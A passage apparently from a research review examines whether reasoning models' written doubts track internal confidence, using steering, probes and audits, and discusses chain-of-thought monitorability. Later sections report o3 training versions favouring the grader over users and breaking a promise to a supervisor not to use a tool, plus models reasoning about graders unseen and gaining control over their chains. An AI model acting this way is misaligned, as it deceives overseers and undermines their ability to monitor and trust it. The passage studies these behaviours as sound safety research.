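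The exception is only partial, because in all three models a higher level on the confidence direction goes with a lower probability of a backtracking word (the correlation is −0.46 in the distilled model). About 38% of the distilled model's earlier proposals are followed by something other than a listed word, such as a restatement. If the level is unusually high at those proposals, that could hide its relation with stopping.

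### What happens over the rest of the chain

A change in the next word might not last, so Cheng and colleagues also steered every new token as the models continued from an answer proposal. At each model's best steering strength, steering towards high confidence after earlier proposals shortened the rest of the output by 618 to 1,906 tokens and reduced the number of further proposals by two to six. Steering towards low confidence added 1,877 to 3,472 tokens and three to six proposals. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points.

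The small change in accuracy is the net result of two opposite effects. Cheng and colleagues separately examined wrong proposals that the model could recover from and right proposals that it might abandon. The results for Olmo are typical, though the pattern was weaker in Qwen.

| Steering of Olmo 3 32B | Wrong proposals that ended right | Right proposals that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Towards high confidence | 11% | 4% |
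| None | 16% | 7% |
| Towards low confidence | 18% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 270 continuations, so the smaller differences could be chance. Still, steering seems to make the model more or less likely to stop without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic with a better estimate would improve both columns.

Cheng and colleagues then steered weakly towards high confidence from the first token. This shortened chains by 8% to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, but that is only six fewer correct answers in 120 attempts and could be chance. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered much of the lost accuracy but shrank the savings by 48% to 64%. They argue that extra confidence does the most harm early, when the model is making choices it may need to reconsider.

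Olmo's wording changed along with its behaviour. In one AIME problem, Olmo proposed the correct answer, 107, and then doubted it. When Cheng and colleagues regenerated the sentence with added confidence, Olmo wrote "So I'll go with 107" and stopped. This would happen on either route that begins with an internal estimate, so the example doesn't show whether the confident words helped the model to stop.

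### Features active just before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) started from the word "wait" instead of from confidence. They trained a *crosscoder* on the hidden states of a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters and those of its base model. A crosscoder is a network that learns to rebuild the hidden states of two related models from a small number of active features, each of which corresponds to a direction in the hidden states.

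They then estimated how much each of the 32,768 features contributes to the probability of "wait" at the token just before it. For a feature with activation f and direction v, the estimate is

m ≈ f × (v · ∇M),

where M is the total probability of "wait" in its various spellings and ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to the hidden state. If f is 2 and moving along v raises M by 0.03 per unit, the feature contributes about 0.06. They kept the 50 features that promoted the word most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

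Many of the features that promote "wait" seem to represent little more than the word itself. Strengthening them quickly produced strings of "wait wait wait". The features that suppress it were more varied. When Troitskii and colleagues steered along them, the model sometimes returned to its initial approach, recalled irrelevant facts, expressed uncertainty or concluded. A low probability of "wait" can therefore come from several internal states, only some of which resemble confidence.

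They tried four of the features on 100 MATH problems, steering only the first 100 tokens.

| Feature's usual effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|
| suppresses it | 84% | +28% |
| suppresses it | 81% | +39% |
| suppresses it | 79% | +21% |
| promotes it | 61% | +45% |

Accuracy without steering was 81%. Strengthening features that suppress "wait" made the output longer, so using the word less often doesn't necessarily mean less reasoning. The descriptions of the features' effects are less well supported because they come from continuations of a single problem about prime numbers, some of which were barely coherent.

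### Rewriting the sentence

To test the effect of the words themselves, Cheng and colleagues took earlier proposals that were followed by a backtracking word. They either replaced each proposal with a more confident sentence or added such a sentence after it, and used the neutral sentence "So the answer is X" as a control. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of continuations that ended the reasoning within 128 tokens. Without any change, that share was 3% to 11%.

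| Change | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a neutral sentence | +1.6 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Replace with a confident sentence | +3.0 | +6.6 | +15.2 |
| Add a neutral sentence | +6.2 | +18.2 | +23.8 |
| Add a confident sentence | +15.9 | +27.3 | +44.2 |
| Steer one token towards high confidence | +10.5 | +15.6 | +26.2 |

Adding a confident sentence had a larger effect than steering in all three models, so words can affect whether a model stops. But much of the effect comes from restating the answer. In Qwen, a neutral sentence that restates the answer accounts for 18.2 of the 27.3 points, which leaves 9.1 for the confident wording. Some of that remainder may not come from confidence either, because one of the confident sentences, "Therefore, my final answer is X", also signals that the reasoning is over.

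In Qwen, steering lowered the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word by about 70 percentage points, compared with 14 for the added confident sentence. But it raised how often the model stopped soon afterward by only 15.6 points. When steering removed the "Wait", the model usually continued in some other way, so the probability of "Wait" is a poor measure of whether the model will continue.

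The result was different when Cheng and colleagues introduced doubt. They took proposals at which the models had stopped and either replaced them with hesitant versions, such as "Perhaps the answer is X", or added a hesitant sentence after them. In Qwen, replacing the proposal lowered the share of continuations that ended within 256 tokens by 15.8 percentage points, while adding a sentence lowered it by 4.6. Steering towards low confidence lowered it by 27.8 points. They conclude that steering influences stopping more reliably, although adding a confident sentence is a clear exception.

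The comparison is also uneven because steering changed a single token, while an added sentence gives the model a dozen or so new tokens to attend to. Those tokens have their own hidden states, so the sentence could work by raising the model's internal estimate.

### Does the model use the checks it writes?

Zhao and colleagues approach the words from the other end, with the step scores that the last section mentioned. Let C be the steps before step s, and y* the answer the model gives after its full chain. They make an altered step s′ and altered earlier steps C′ by adding or subtracting up to 3 from the numbers. After each version, they append "The final result is" and read the probability of y*. Two differences go into the score:

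N = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

S = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

The *True-Thinking Score* of a step s is TTS(s) = ½(|N| + |S|). N measures whether the answer needs the step when the earlier work is intact, and S measures whether the step can lead to the answer when the earlier work is faulty. A step that checks correct work may have an N of zero but a large S.

An invented example is the step "There are 16 of those, and 83 − 16 = 67". If altering this step lowers the probability of 67 from 0.98 to 0.70 when the earlier steps are intact, N is 0.28. If altering it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.10 when the earlier steps are also altered, S is 0.50. The score is the average of N and S, (0.28 + 0.50)/2 = 0.39.

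A real check from Nemotron3-Nano scored far lower. The model had simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then worked through it again. Altering this check changed the probability of cot x by 6.4 × 10⁻¹² with the earlier steps intact and by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ with them altered, which gives a score of about 3.2 × 10⁻¹². The check was redundant when the derivation was intact. The second figure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been sure of cot x whatever the text contained, or it may have lost the answer once the derivation was wrong and the check could not restore it.

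Very low scores are common on MATH. Nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, the average score was around 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. The score still identifies steps that matter. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps mostly preserved its accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

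They then tried to make models use steps they had been ignoring. They averaged the hidden states of steps that scored at least 0.9, subtracted the average for steps that scored zero, and added the result to the hidden states of a chosen step, leaving its text unchanged. One test used cases where a model had ignored a step with wrong numbers and answered correctly. For a distilled Qwen model on MATH, adding this vector made 49.8% of those correct answers wrong, compared with 2.0% for a random vector.

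In the most relevant test, Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the earlier steps contained errors and the model wrote a correct self-check, but then ignored it and answered wrongly. Steering the tokens of the check at the best layer recovered the correct answer in about 51% of cases. Because every case began with a wrong answer, any disturbance could only raise accuracy. In a related test that also began with wrong answers, random vectors corrected 21% to 77% of them, depending on the model and the problems.

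Even with that caveat, the result adds to the three routes, because whether a written judgment affects the answer depends partly on the hidden states that accompany it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, steering a step also increased the model's attention to it by an average of 193%. A correct judgment such as "multiples of 6 are counted twice" might therefore change the answer in one chain but not in another.

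### Is this a fair test of "Wait"?

The score works better for calculations than for doubts. Changing the number in "Wait, multiples of 6 are counted twice" gives something like "Wait, multiples of 8 are counted twice". Because both versions express the same doubt, comparing them measures the effect of the 6 but not the effect of the "Wait".

If a sentence contains no numbers, such as "Wait, let me check that", Zhao and colleagues delete it. This removes the doubt, but they then ask for an answer immediately, before the model can carry out the check. In the 83-to-67 trace, the chance of reaching 67 was 0.84 after "Wait" and 0.13 after anything else. If the model had to answer immediately, the chance might be 0.04 with "Wait" and 0.02 without it. The word would then appear to have almost no effect, although it decides the outcome in most attempts.

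The score also doesn't measure whether a step affects when the model stops. A model that has reached 67 may write "Wait" and spend another thousand tokens confirming it. The score for "Wait" is near zero because the answer doesn't change, even though the word may have determined everything the model did next. A low score therefore shows that a step had little direct influence on the answer. This is enough to call a calculation redundant, but not to conclude that an expression of doubt had no effect.

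### Adding doubt and taking it away

Letting the model continue is a fairer test. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* describes such an experiment with two Qwen3 base models, which rarely question their own work. The researchers took chains that had ended in a wrong answer and cut them off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length. They then sampled four continuations, either with nothing added or with a short phrase added, such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right."

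Around 15% of the failed chains recovered with an added phrase. Without one, recovery fell almost to zero for chains cut at 90%, where the gap between the two conditions was widest. The phrases didn't identify an error, and those expressing doubt worked about as well as those announcing a second look. So words can start a useful re-check even when no internal doubt produced them, as the third route requires.

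But all of these chains were wrong, so doubt was always appropriate. Adding the same phrase to correct chains might turn some right answers wrong. So the experiment shows that written doubt can cause a correction, but not that models write doubt where it will help.

The researchers also prevented two distilled models from using nine words that can express doubt, including "wait", "maybe", "might" and "check", and performance dropped by around 10%. Some of those words do more than express doubt, which may account for part of the drop. The models sometimes found other ways to express uncertainty, which suggests that whatever produced the doubt was still there when its usual words were blocked, as we would expect if an internal state came first.

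Removing the habit by fine-tuning did more damage. The researchers asked each model to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, kept 800 correct solutions, and fine-tuned the model on them. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3% (24 problems to 13). But solutions that express no uncertainty probably also contain fewer re-checks, so this training may have removed the checking along with the words. Some of the loss could also come from the fine-tuning itself, because the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original, not with one fine-tuned on 800 ordinary solutions.

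### Is an unwritten assessment inert?

The same paper uses these results to support the claim from the last section that an internal assessment has no influence until the model writes it down. The paper calls writing down the assessment *epistemic verbalization*.

The claim overlooks the stored hidden states of earlier tokens, which later tokens can use. But the text determines those states. This is a problem for the formal version of the argument, which depends on an internal assessment containing information about the answer that the text doesn't. The network computes the assessment from the text without any randomness, so the assessment can't add information in the strict sense of information theory. It does provide the results of computation already done on the text. For example, the question and "50 + 33 = 83" together imply the double counting, but detecting it still takes computation.

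The paper also offers a proof that occasional written doubt is enough for a model to become certain. Let H₀ be the initial entropy of the answer and η a low target. Suppose that, while entropy is above η, each token has at least a probability ρ of expressing doubt, and that each such token lowers entropy by at least δ. Then the expected number of tokens needed to reach the target is at most

(H₀ − η) / (ρδ).

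With four equally likely options, H₀ is 2 bits. If η is 0.1, ρ is 0.02 and δ is 0.1, the limit is 1.9/0.002 = 950 tokens. This result depends on the doubtful assumption that every expression of doubt lowers entropy. In the earlier example, "Wait" changed a 97–3 split between 83 and 67 to an even one. This raised entropy from 0.19 bits to 1 bit, and the word was useful because of that rise. Low entropy also means only that the model is certain, and it might be certain of a wrong answer such as 83.

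Steering directly tests whether unwritten assessments have any influence. Zhao and colleagues changed the hidden states of an already written step without changing any words, and the answer that followed changed, so unwritten states can influence the answer.

The paper's own data support this too. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of successful corrections came without any visible contradiction or failed check. If nothing in the text exposed the mistake, something unwritten probably prompted the model to look for it. These doubts weren't very accurate, since only 16% to 37% of them, depending on the model, occurred in chains that had gone wrong.

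### Acting on confidence without writing anything

Models make some decisions without a chance to write out their doubts. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options, first without and then with a fifth option to decline to answer. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B had to reply with a single digit, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

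GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. The calibrated probability of its chosen answer in the first round predicted whether it would decline far better than the question's difficulty did. In another round, the researchers told it to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold and not to write the confidence down. It declined more often at higher thresholds, and its earlier confidence still predicted which questions it declined. But it was very cautious. When its confidence was 80%, a threshold of only about 46% made it as likely to decline as to answer.

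They then steered Gemma's hidden states at the end of the prompt. Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of questions. At the strongest settings, it declined 66.5% when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to the real answers and 26% to a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

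This part of the evidence is somewhat circular. The steering direction comes from comparing questions where the best answer had a large lead over declining with questions where the lead was small, so it may encode the choice to decline as well as confidence in the answer. The measure of the shift also includes the probability of declining, which is close to the outcome the measure is meant to explain.

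Another of their results doesn't depend on steering. In a separate pass, they asked each model to rate its confidence in the answer it had given. The ratings helped predict which questions four models would decline, even after accounting for the answer's probability, but they were worse than that probability at predicting which answers were correct. A verbal judgment can therefore come from the same source as a model's behaviour without being an especially good estimate of success.

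Declining a question resembles refusing to commit to 83, but it is a single choice between listed options. A reasoning model decides repeatedly over thousands of tokens, and each time it can read the doubts it has already written. The study shows that confidence can affect a decision without being written down, but it doesn't show that this is usual in a long chain of thought.

### A model that changes its mind without words

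A different kind of model can reverse its answer without writing any text. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its hidden state through the same four layers instead of writing out its working. Because it was trained with varying numbers of passes, researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give.

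They ran 30 passes on each of 260 multiple-choice questions, with the options in 25 different orders. They counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three passes, another then led for at least three, and the model ended with the second. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and later changed to "echinoderm".

The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher with a reversal than without one, which implies about 39% without one if the difference is relative. They conclude that revising makes the model more accurate, but the comparison doesn't show this because the questions that prompt a reversal may differ from the others. A better test would stop the model before each reversal and compare its accuracy at that point with its final accuracy.

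When the model abandoned a wrong option, 72% of the time it was the one closest in meaning to the question, compared with about a third by chance. The model's predictions also took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. So the hidden states alone can support something like trying an answer and rejecting it.

Ordinary reasoning models have less room to backtrack without writing. Each token passes once through a fixed number of layers, so any longer process has to continue through later tokens, either in their words or in their hidden states. Huginn shows that a model can backtrack without writing down doubt, but a model that writes its working may still depend on written doubt.

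### What steering leaves open

As noted earlier, steering can alter behaviour that something else normally controls. That caution applies to the distilled model that Cheng and colleagues studied. Steering along the confidence direction strongly affects the model's backtracking, but ordinary variation along that direction doesn't predict where the model stops.

The size of the change also matters, because large changes could produce hidden states that never occur naturally. In their single-token experiments at full strength, Cheng and colleagues added a vector as long as the average hidden state at that point in the network. Troitskii and colleagues added vectors up to one and a half times as long as the hidden state. The change in Gemma's hidden states was at most 6% of their usual size, and it was 10% when Cheng and colleagues steered from the first token. Those two results are better evidence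 about normal behaviour, though the second effect was modest.

Steering too strongly also breaks the model. When Cheng and colleagues raised the strength of their low-confidence steering in Qwen from 0.25 to 0.5, output after earlier proposals grew by almost 20,000 tokens and overall accuracy fell by 41 points. An experimenter who looked only at length might mistake this breakdown for extreme self-doubt.

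None of these experiments separates the first two routes, because steering towards low confidence produces both more doubtful words and more re-checking. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to lower confidence within its natural range while blocking expressions of doubt. The doubtful words would be a by-product if the model still rechecked its count of the multiples of 6, and necessary for re-checking if it stopped at 83. The block would have to cover more than a list of words, since models that can't write "wait" express the same doubt in other ways.

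## What the text would need to serve as an inspectable value signal

A person reading a chain of thought has only the text and can't steer hidden states or sample hundreds of continuations. They can use the text as they would use a critic's output only if the fourth condition holds, which is that a comment appears wherever an assessment changes the course of the solution. The absence of a comment then shows that no assessment changed the course at that point.

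The argument for relying on the text in this way has four premises:

1. People can read it.
2. It contains the judgments that matter.
3. Its words keep their meaning when developers train the model further.
4. It reveals what counts as success.

The reader will probably notice if the first premise is false. The other three are more dangerous because the text can still read well when they are false.

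### Reading the words

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that difficult reasoning has to appear in the text. Attention carries information only to higher layers, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written tokens. These tokens are usually ordinary language because the model first learned from human writing.

But someone can understand "Wait" without knowing whether it goes with a 30% or a 90% chance of success. That chance differs between models, as does the word they use most often to express doubt. Few people will read a chain of 30,000 tokens, so another language model will usually read it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score how legible a chain is. Language models also make mistakes as readers, however. GPT-5.2 did worse than a classifier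 based on word frequencies at telling when Qwen3-32B was about to stop thinking.

Both problems are manageable, since researchers can check a model's comments and the AI reader's verdicts against chains whose outcomes they know.

### Judgments that never reach the page

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also proposes a measure of coverage, which is whether the chain contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A value signal must also include a judgment of whether the answer is right. "50 + 33 − 16 = 67" contains enough reasoning to reach 67, but no such judgment.

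Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model must write out to do a task from reasoning that it merely tends to write out. Most verbal judgments are probably the second kind.

 

In a long calculation, the model probably has to write down its intermediate results, but it doesn't have to write down its doubts about them, since it can carry an assessment forward in its hidden states, as Gemma did. The argument from necessity therefore gives more reason to trust the written calculations than the comments on them.

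One defence of the second premise is that a rejected approach usually leaves a trace in the text. If a model abandons algebra and starts counting cases, a reader can tell that it rejected the algebra even if it never wrote "wait". DeepSeek-R1's text also did not lag behind the probe on hard questions, where warnings matter most.

A decision to carry on with a failing approach leaves no such trace. On easy questions, R1 becomes certain early without reporting it, so the lack of a written comment doesn't mean the model is undecided. Some written self-checks also have little effect on the answer, so a reader can't assume that the written comments are the ones that influenced it.

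### An audit of the silences

To measure coverage, an auditor has to examine the points where the model wrote nothing as well as those where it commented. That means fixing the checkpoints in advance, for example after each fifth of a finished chain, and recording four things at each one:

- The *spontaneous judgment* is whatever the model has written about its work since the last checkpoint, or "none". The auditor turns it into a probability using other chains from the same model. If 40% of points with a comment like "that can't be right" lead to success, the comment counts as 0.40. "None" gets its own figure in the same way.
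- The *elicited confidence* is the model's rating of its chance of finishing with a correct answer. The auditor asks for it in a copy of the chain, so that the question can't affect the original.
- The *probe output* comes from a probe trained on sampled values from other problems. A probe for the current answer's correctness would measure something else.
- The *sampled value* is the share of 100 continuations that end correctly.

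Here is an invented example.

| Checkpoint | Spontaneous judgment | As a probability | Elicited confidence | Probe | Sampled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | "this checks out" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | none | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | "that can't be right" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | "this checks out" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

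The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. For a forecast q and a true value V, the expected score is

(q − V)² + V(1 − V).

The second term is chance that no forecast can remove. Treating the sampled values as exact, it averages 0.172 over the five checkpoints.

| Forecast | Average squared error, (q − V)² | Brier score |
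|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous judgment | 0.071 | 0.243 |
| Elicited confidence | 0.102 | 0.274 |
| Probe | 0.004 | 0.176 |
| Always 0.64, the average value | 0.058 | 0.230 |

The text does slightly worse than a constant forecast, and about 85% of its error comes from the third checkpoint, where the model wrote nothing. If the auditor had scored only the three checkpoints with comments, the text's average error would have been 0.017.

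Between the third and fourth checkpoints, the text's figure falls from 0.75 to 0.40 while the true value rises from 0.20 to 0.60, because the model expresses doubt just as it starts to recover. A reader who gave up on the attempt at "that can't be right" would do so when its chance of success was rising.

When the text and the probe disagree, the sampled value helps to explain why.

| Text | Probe | Sampled value | Likely explanation |
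|---|---|---|---|
| silent or favourable | low | low | the hidden states contained a warning that the text left out |
| silent or favourable | low | high | the probe is wrong, perhaps because the subject is new to it |
| doubtful | high | high | the doubt is a habit, or concerns a step that no longer matters |
| doubtful | high | low | the text contains a warning that the probe missed |

The third checkpoint is an example of the first row. It shows that the network contained information a reader lacked, but not that the model used it. The auditor would have to test that by steering.

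Comparing the text with the probe won't reveal cases where both are favourable but the sampled value is low. These cases may be common, judging by the failures that Subhnil and colleagues' correctness probe missed.

The audit also requires many continuations. With 100 at each checkpoint, a value of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.04, so chance can't explain the gap at the third checkpoint. But five checkpoints require 500 continuations for a single chain, and each continuation needs an answer that someone can check. An auditor would therefore examine a sample of chains and use the results to decide how far to trust the rest.

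### Rewarding accurate judgments

If an audit finds the words inaccurate, developers could train the model to judge better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen models only to judge their own answers. Each model attempted a batch of problems, and a program marked its answers right or wrong. The model was then shown a problem with one of its answers and rewarded if its verdict matched the mark. Each training batch had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approved every answer would be rewarded only half the time.

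They then tested how often the models correctly judged solutions by a distilled DeepSeek model.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on answers did little to improve the smallest model's judgment and made the mid-sized model's worse. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that such training improves first answers more than later re-checks. But for the largest model, training to judge was less than a point better than training to answer, so the advantage may not hold for much larger models.

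The models trained to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to answer. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to judge averaged 38.4% accuracy, against 38.9% for the one trained to answer, and used about a quarter of the tokens. It also recovered more often when GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions. Chen and colleagues infer that it checks its work at better moments. Shorter output and better recovery are only indirect evidence of this, because neither shows where the unprompted checks occur.

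A confidence rating can express more than a verdict can. To train one, a developer could have the model state a probability c with its answer and give it the reward

r − (r − c)².

If the chance of success is V, the expected reward is V² − (c − V)². The best rating is therefore c = V, which earns V², so a higher chance of success earns more. Without the first r, a model could get the maximum reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and rating them 0.

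Training of this general kind has worked before, for the critic of Shan and colleagues and for the Gemma model that Cacioli fine-tuned.

Both methods directly train the model's written estimate to match the outcome, and neither compares it with the hidden states. The text can therefore become a better forecast of success while becoming a less accurate report of the model's internal estimate. Suppose a model's internal estimate on probability puzzles is 0.9, but it gets only 40% of them right. Training could teach it to write "about 40%" whenever it recognises such a puzzle, while the internal estimate that influences when it stops remains at 0.9.

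Training might instead correct the internal estimate, which would improve both the estimate and the stated confidence. An auditor could test this by steering the estimate after training and checking whether the stated confidence changes with it. The calibrated model that Yang and colleagues studied is a reason for caution, since its ratings didn't seem to depend mainly on its reasoning.

A good forecast may be enough for someone deciding whether to accept an answer, but someone trying to understand why the model stopped needs a report. Both methods train responses to a prompt about a finished answer, so neither directly supplies an estimate at the points mid-chain where the model writes none.

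### Detecting a failure without repairing it

A warning of likely failure is most useful if someone can act on it. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) tested whether a model could repair a solution once a probe had flagged it. The researchers paused Qwen3 and Olmo models partway through their solutions and had them write questions about their own work. The probe used the hidden states before and after each question to estimate the chance of a correct final answer. Its targets came from repeated continuations, much as in the audit above.

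The probe's Brier scores ranged from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.121 for the largest. Some of that improvement may reflect the larger model's higher accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, always forecasting 0.9 gives a Brier score of 0.09.

If the lowest estimate among the questions was 0.6 or less, the researchers sent the question with the highest estimate to a "teacher", usually another copy of the same model. The first model then rewrote the step with the teacher's answer in its context. In the most selective version, they considered only steps that a separate process reward model had also scored poorly.

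The warnings were informative, since the model's usual majority answer was wrong in 51.4% of the cases flagged in the selective version, compared with 21% when the researchers intervened almost everywhere. But the repairs did about as much harm as good. Weighted by number of cases, the published results show that accuracy rose by about 7.4 points where the majority answer had been wrong and fell by about 7.4 points where it had been right, for a net gain of 0.22 points.

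The harm was greatest, at 13.8 points, when all five of the model's earlier attempts had given the right answer. Luo and colleagues suggest that the question itself implies doubt, and that the model treats this doubt as feedback to act on. A written "Wait" could also imply doubt that the model then acts on.

A low value does not necessarily mean that revising will bring a large gain. A warning is a good reason to distrust an answer, start afresh or ask a person to check it, but a weaker reason to tell the model to look again from the same point.

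### Whether the words keep their meaning

An audit covers one version of a model, and its findings may not hold after further training. The third premise has some support, because training that rewards correct answers doesn't directly reward how the chain of thought looks. In OLMo 3, this training made "wait" a somewhat better sign of an error.

Korbak and colleagues nevertheless see readable reasoning as an opportunity that could be lost. Training pressure on the chain or on the answers that follow it can change how well the words reflect the reasoning. New architectures that do more of their reasoning in hidden states could also remove the need to write it down.

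The paper recommends that developers measure *monitorability*, roughly how well an observer can identify what a model is doing, and publish the results for each model. It also recommends that they consider these results when deciding what to train and release, for instance by going back to an earlier version. The paper takes no position on showing chains to users, since visible chains create pressure to make them look safe. A value signal would face the same problem, because developers would have a reason to train away doubts if users disliked seeing them.

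OpenAI's statements have become less reassuring during 2026. In March, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their chains on request. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models and had much more control over its chains. For chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

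OpenAI says in the system card that it remains committed to maintaining monitorability but is uncertain whether its efforts will succeed. In its safety overview of the model, it calls preserving monitorability a core research goal and says it takes the trend seriously. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki also co-authored the paper by Korbak and colleagues. Under the European Union's code of practice, the reporting that paper recommends becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office.

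In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that as models grow more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. It relies on two measures that it calls imperfect: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. On December 2, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

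Both of OpenAI's measures matter for a value signal. A model that can do more without writing has less need to write down its judgments, and one with more control over its chain can add or leave out a "wait" for reasons unrelated to its chance of success. The results of auditing one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for its successor, though none of this shows that verbal judgments have already lost their meaning.

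### Whose success?

Even a perfectly calibrated "this will work" could mean either that the answer will pass the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's output, or that it will do what the user wanted. In mathematics problems with known answers, the two usually coincide, but in programming they can differ. For example, code that returns the expected results for the visible tests and fails on everything else might have a 0.95 probability of passing the grader and a 0.05 probability of doing what the user wanted. Because the reward comes from the grader, a value estimate learned from that reward estimates whether the answer will pass the grader.

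Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested which of these a model pursues. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of programs that use the style, the measure is

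logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't).

A positive result means the model favours the grader. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't be enough, because the model might treat whatever the grader rewards as what users want. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to favour a known party, and it identified that party in most cases.

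They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

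| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. These are training versions of one model on coding tasks, so the effect may not be the same size elsewhere. Still, in the late version, a comment such as "this is the right move" could easily refer to the grader's approval.

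Text has an advantage here because it can specify the kind of success it refers to. In one selected example, the late version reasons that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, promises not to use the tool, and then uses it. A critic's output of 0.9 would not show what kind of success it was estimating. OpenAI's system card has a category for this kind of reasoning, "verbalized metagaming".

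Models don't always write down their reasoning about the grader. On tests designed to reveal the behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained the action without the reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading.

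Comments about users can mislead too. In another transcript, a model decides to follow the users' preference because it expects graders to reward that. Reading the hidden states doesn't remove the ambiguity, because preference training raised value-axis scores even for arbitrary words such as "grapefruit".

The audit can partly address this by scoring every continuation twice, once with the grader and once with hidden tests or a person's judgment of whether the result serves the user. Comments that track only the grader's score are accurate forecasts of that score, but not of whether the result is good.

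### Text, critics and probes

| | Verbal judgments | Separate critic | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | ordinary language, sometimes with reasons | a number, unless the critic also writes its reasoning | a number |
| Accuracy | modest, with no judgment at many points | ranges from near chance to good, depending on training | often good within a subject, but can miss the most confident failures |
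| Extra cost | none to produce, but long chains take time or another model to read | often a second model about as large as the first | very little once trained, but requires access to the hidden states |
| Ease of checking | a reader can verify a stated reason directly | requires outcomes or continuations | requires outcomes or continuations, plus steering to see whether the model uses the information |

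OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading chains can be far more effective for monitoring misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs. The text's main advantage for judging success is that it can contain reasons. Anyone can verify "multiples of 6 are counted twice" without access to the model, and the correction is valid regardless of what the hidden states contained. "This checks out" includes no reason to verify, so a reader has to rely on how often that model's approvals have been right.

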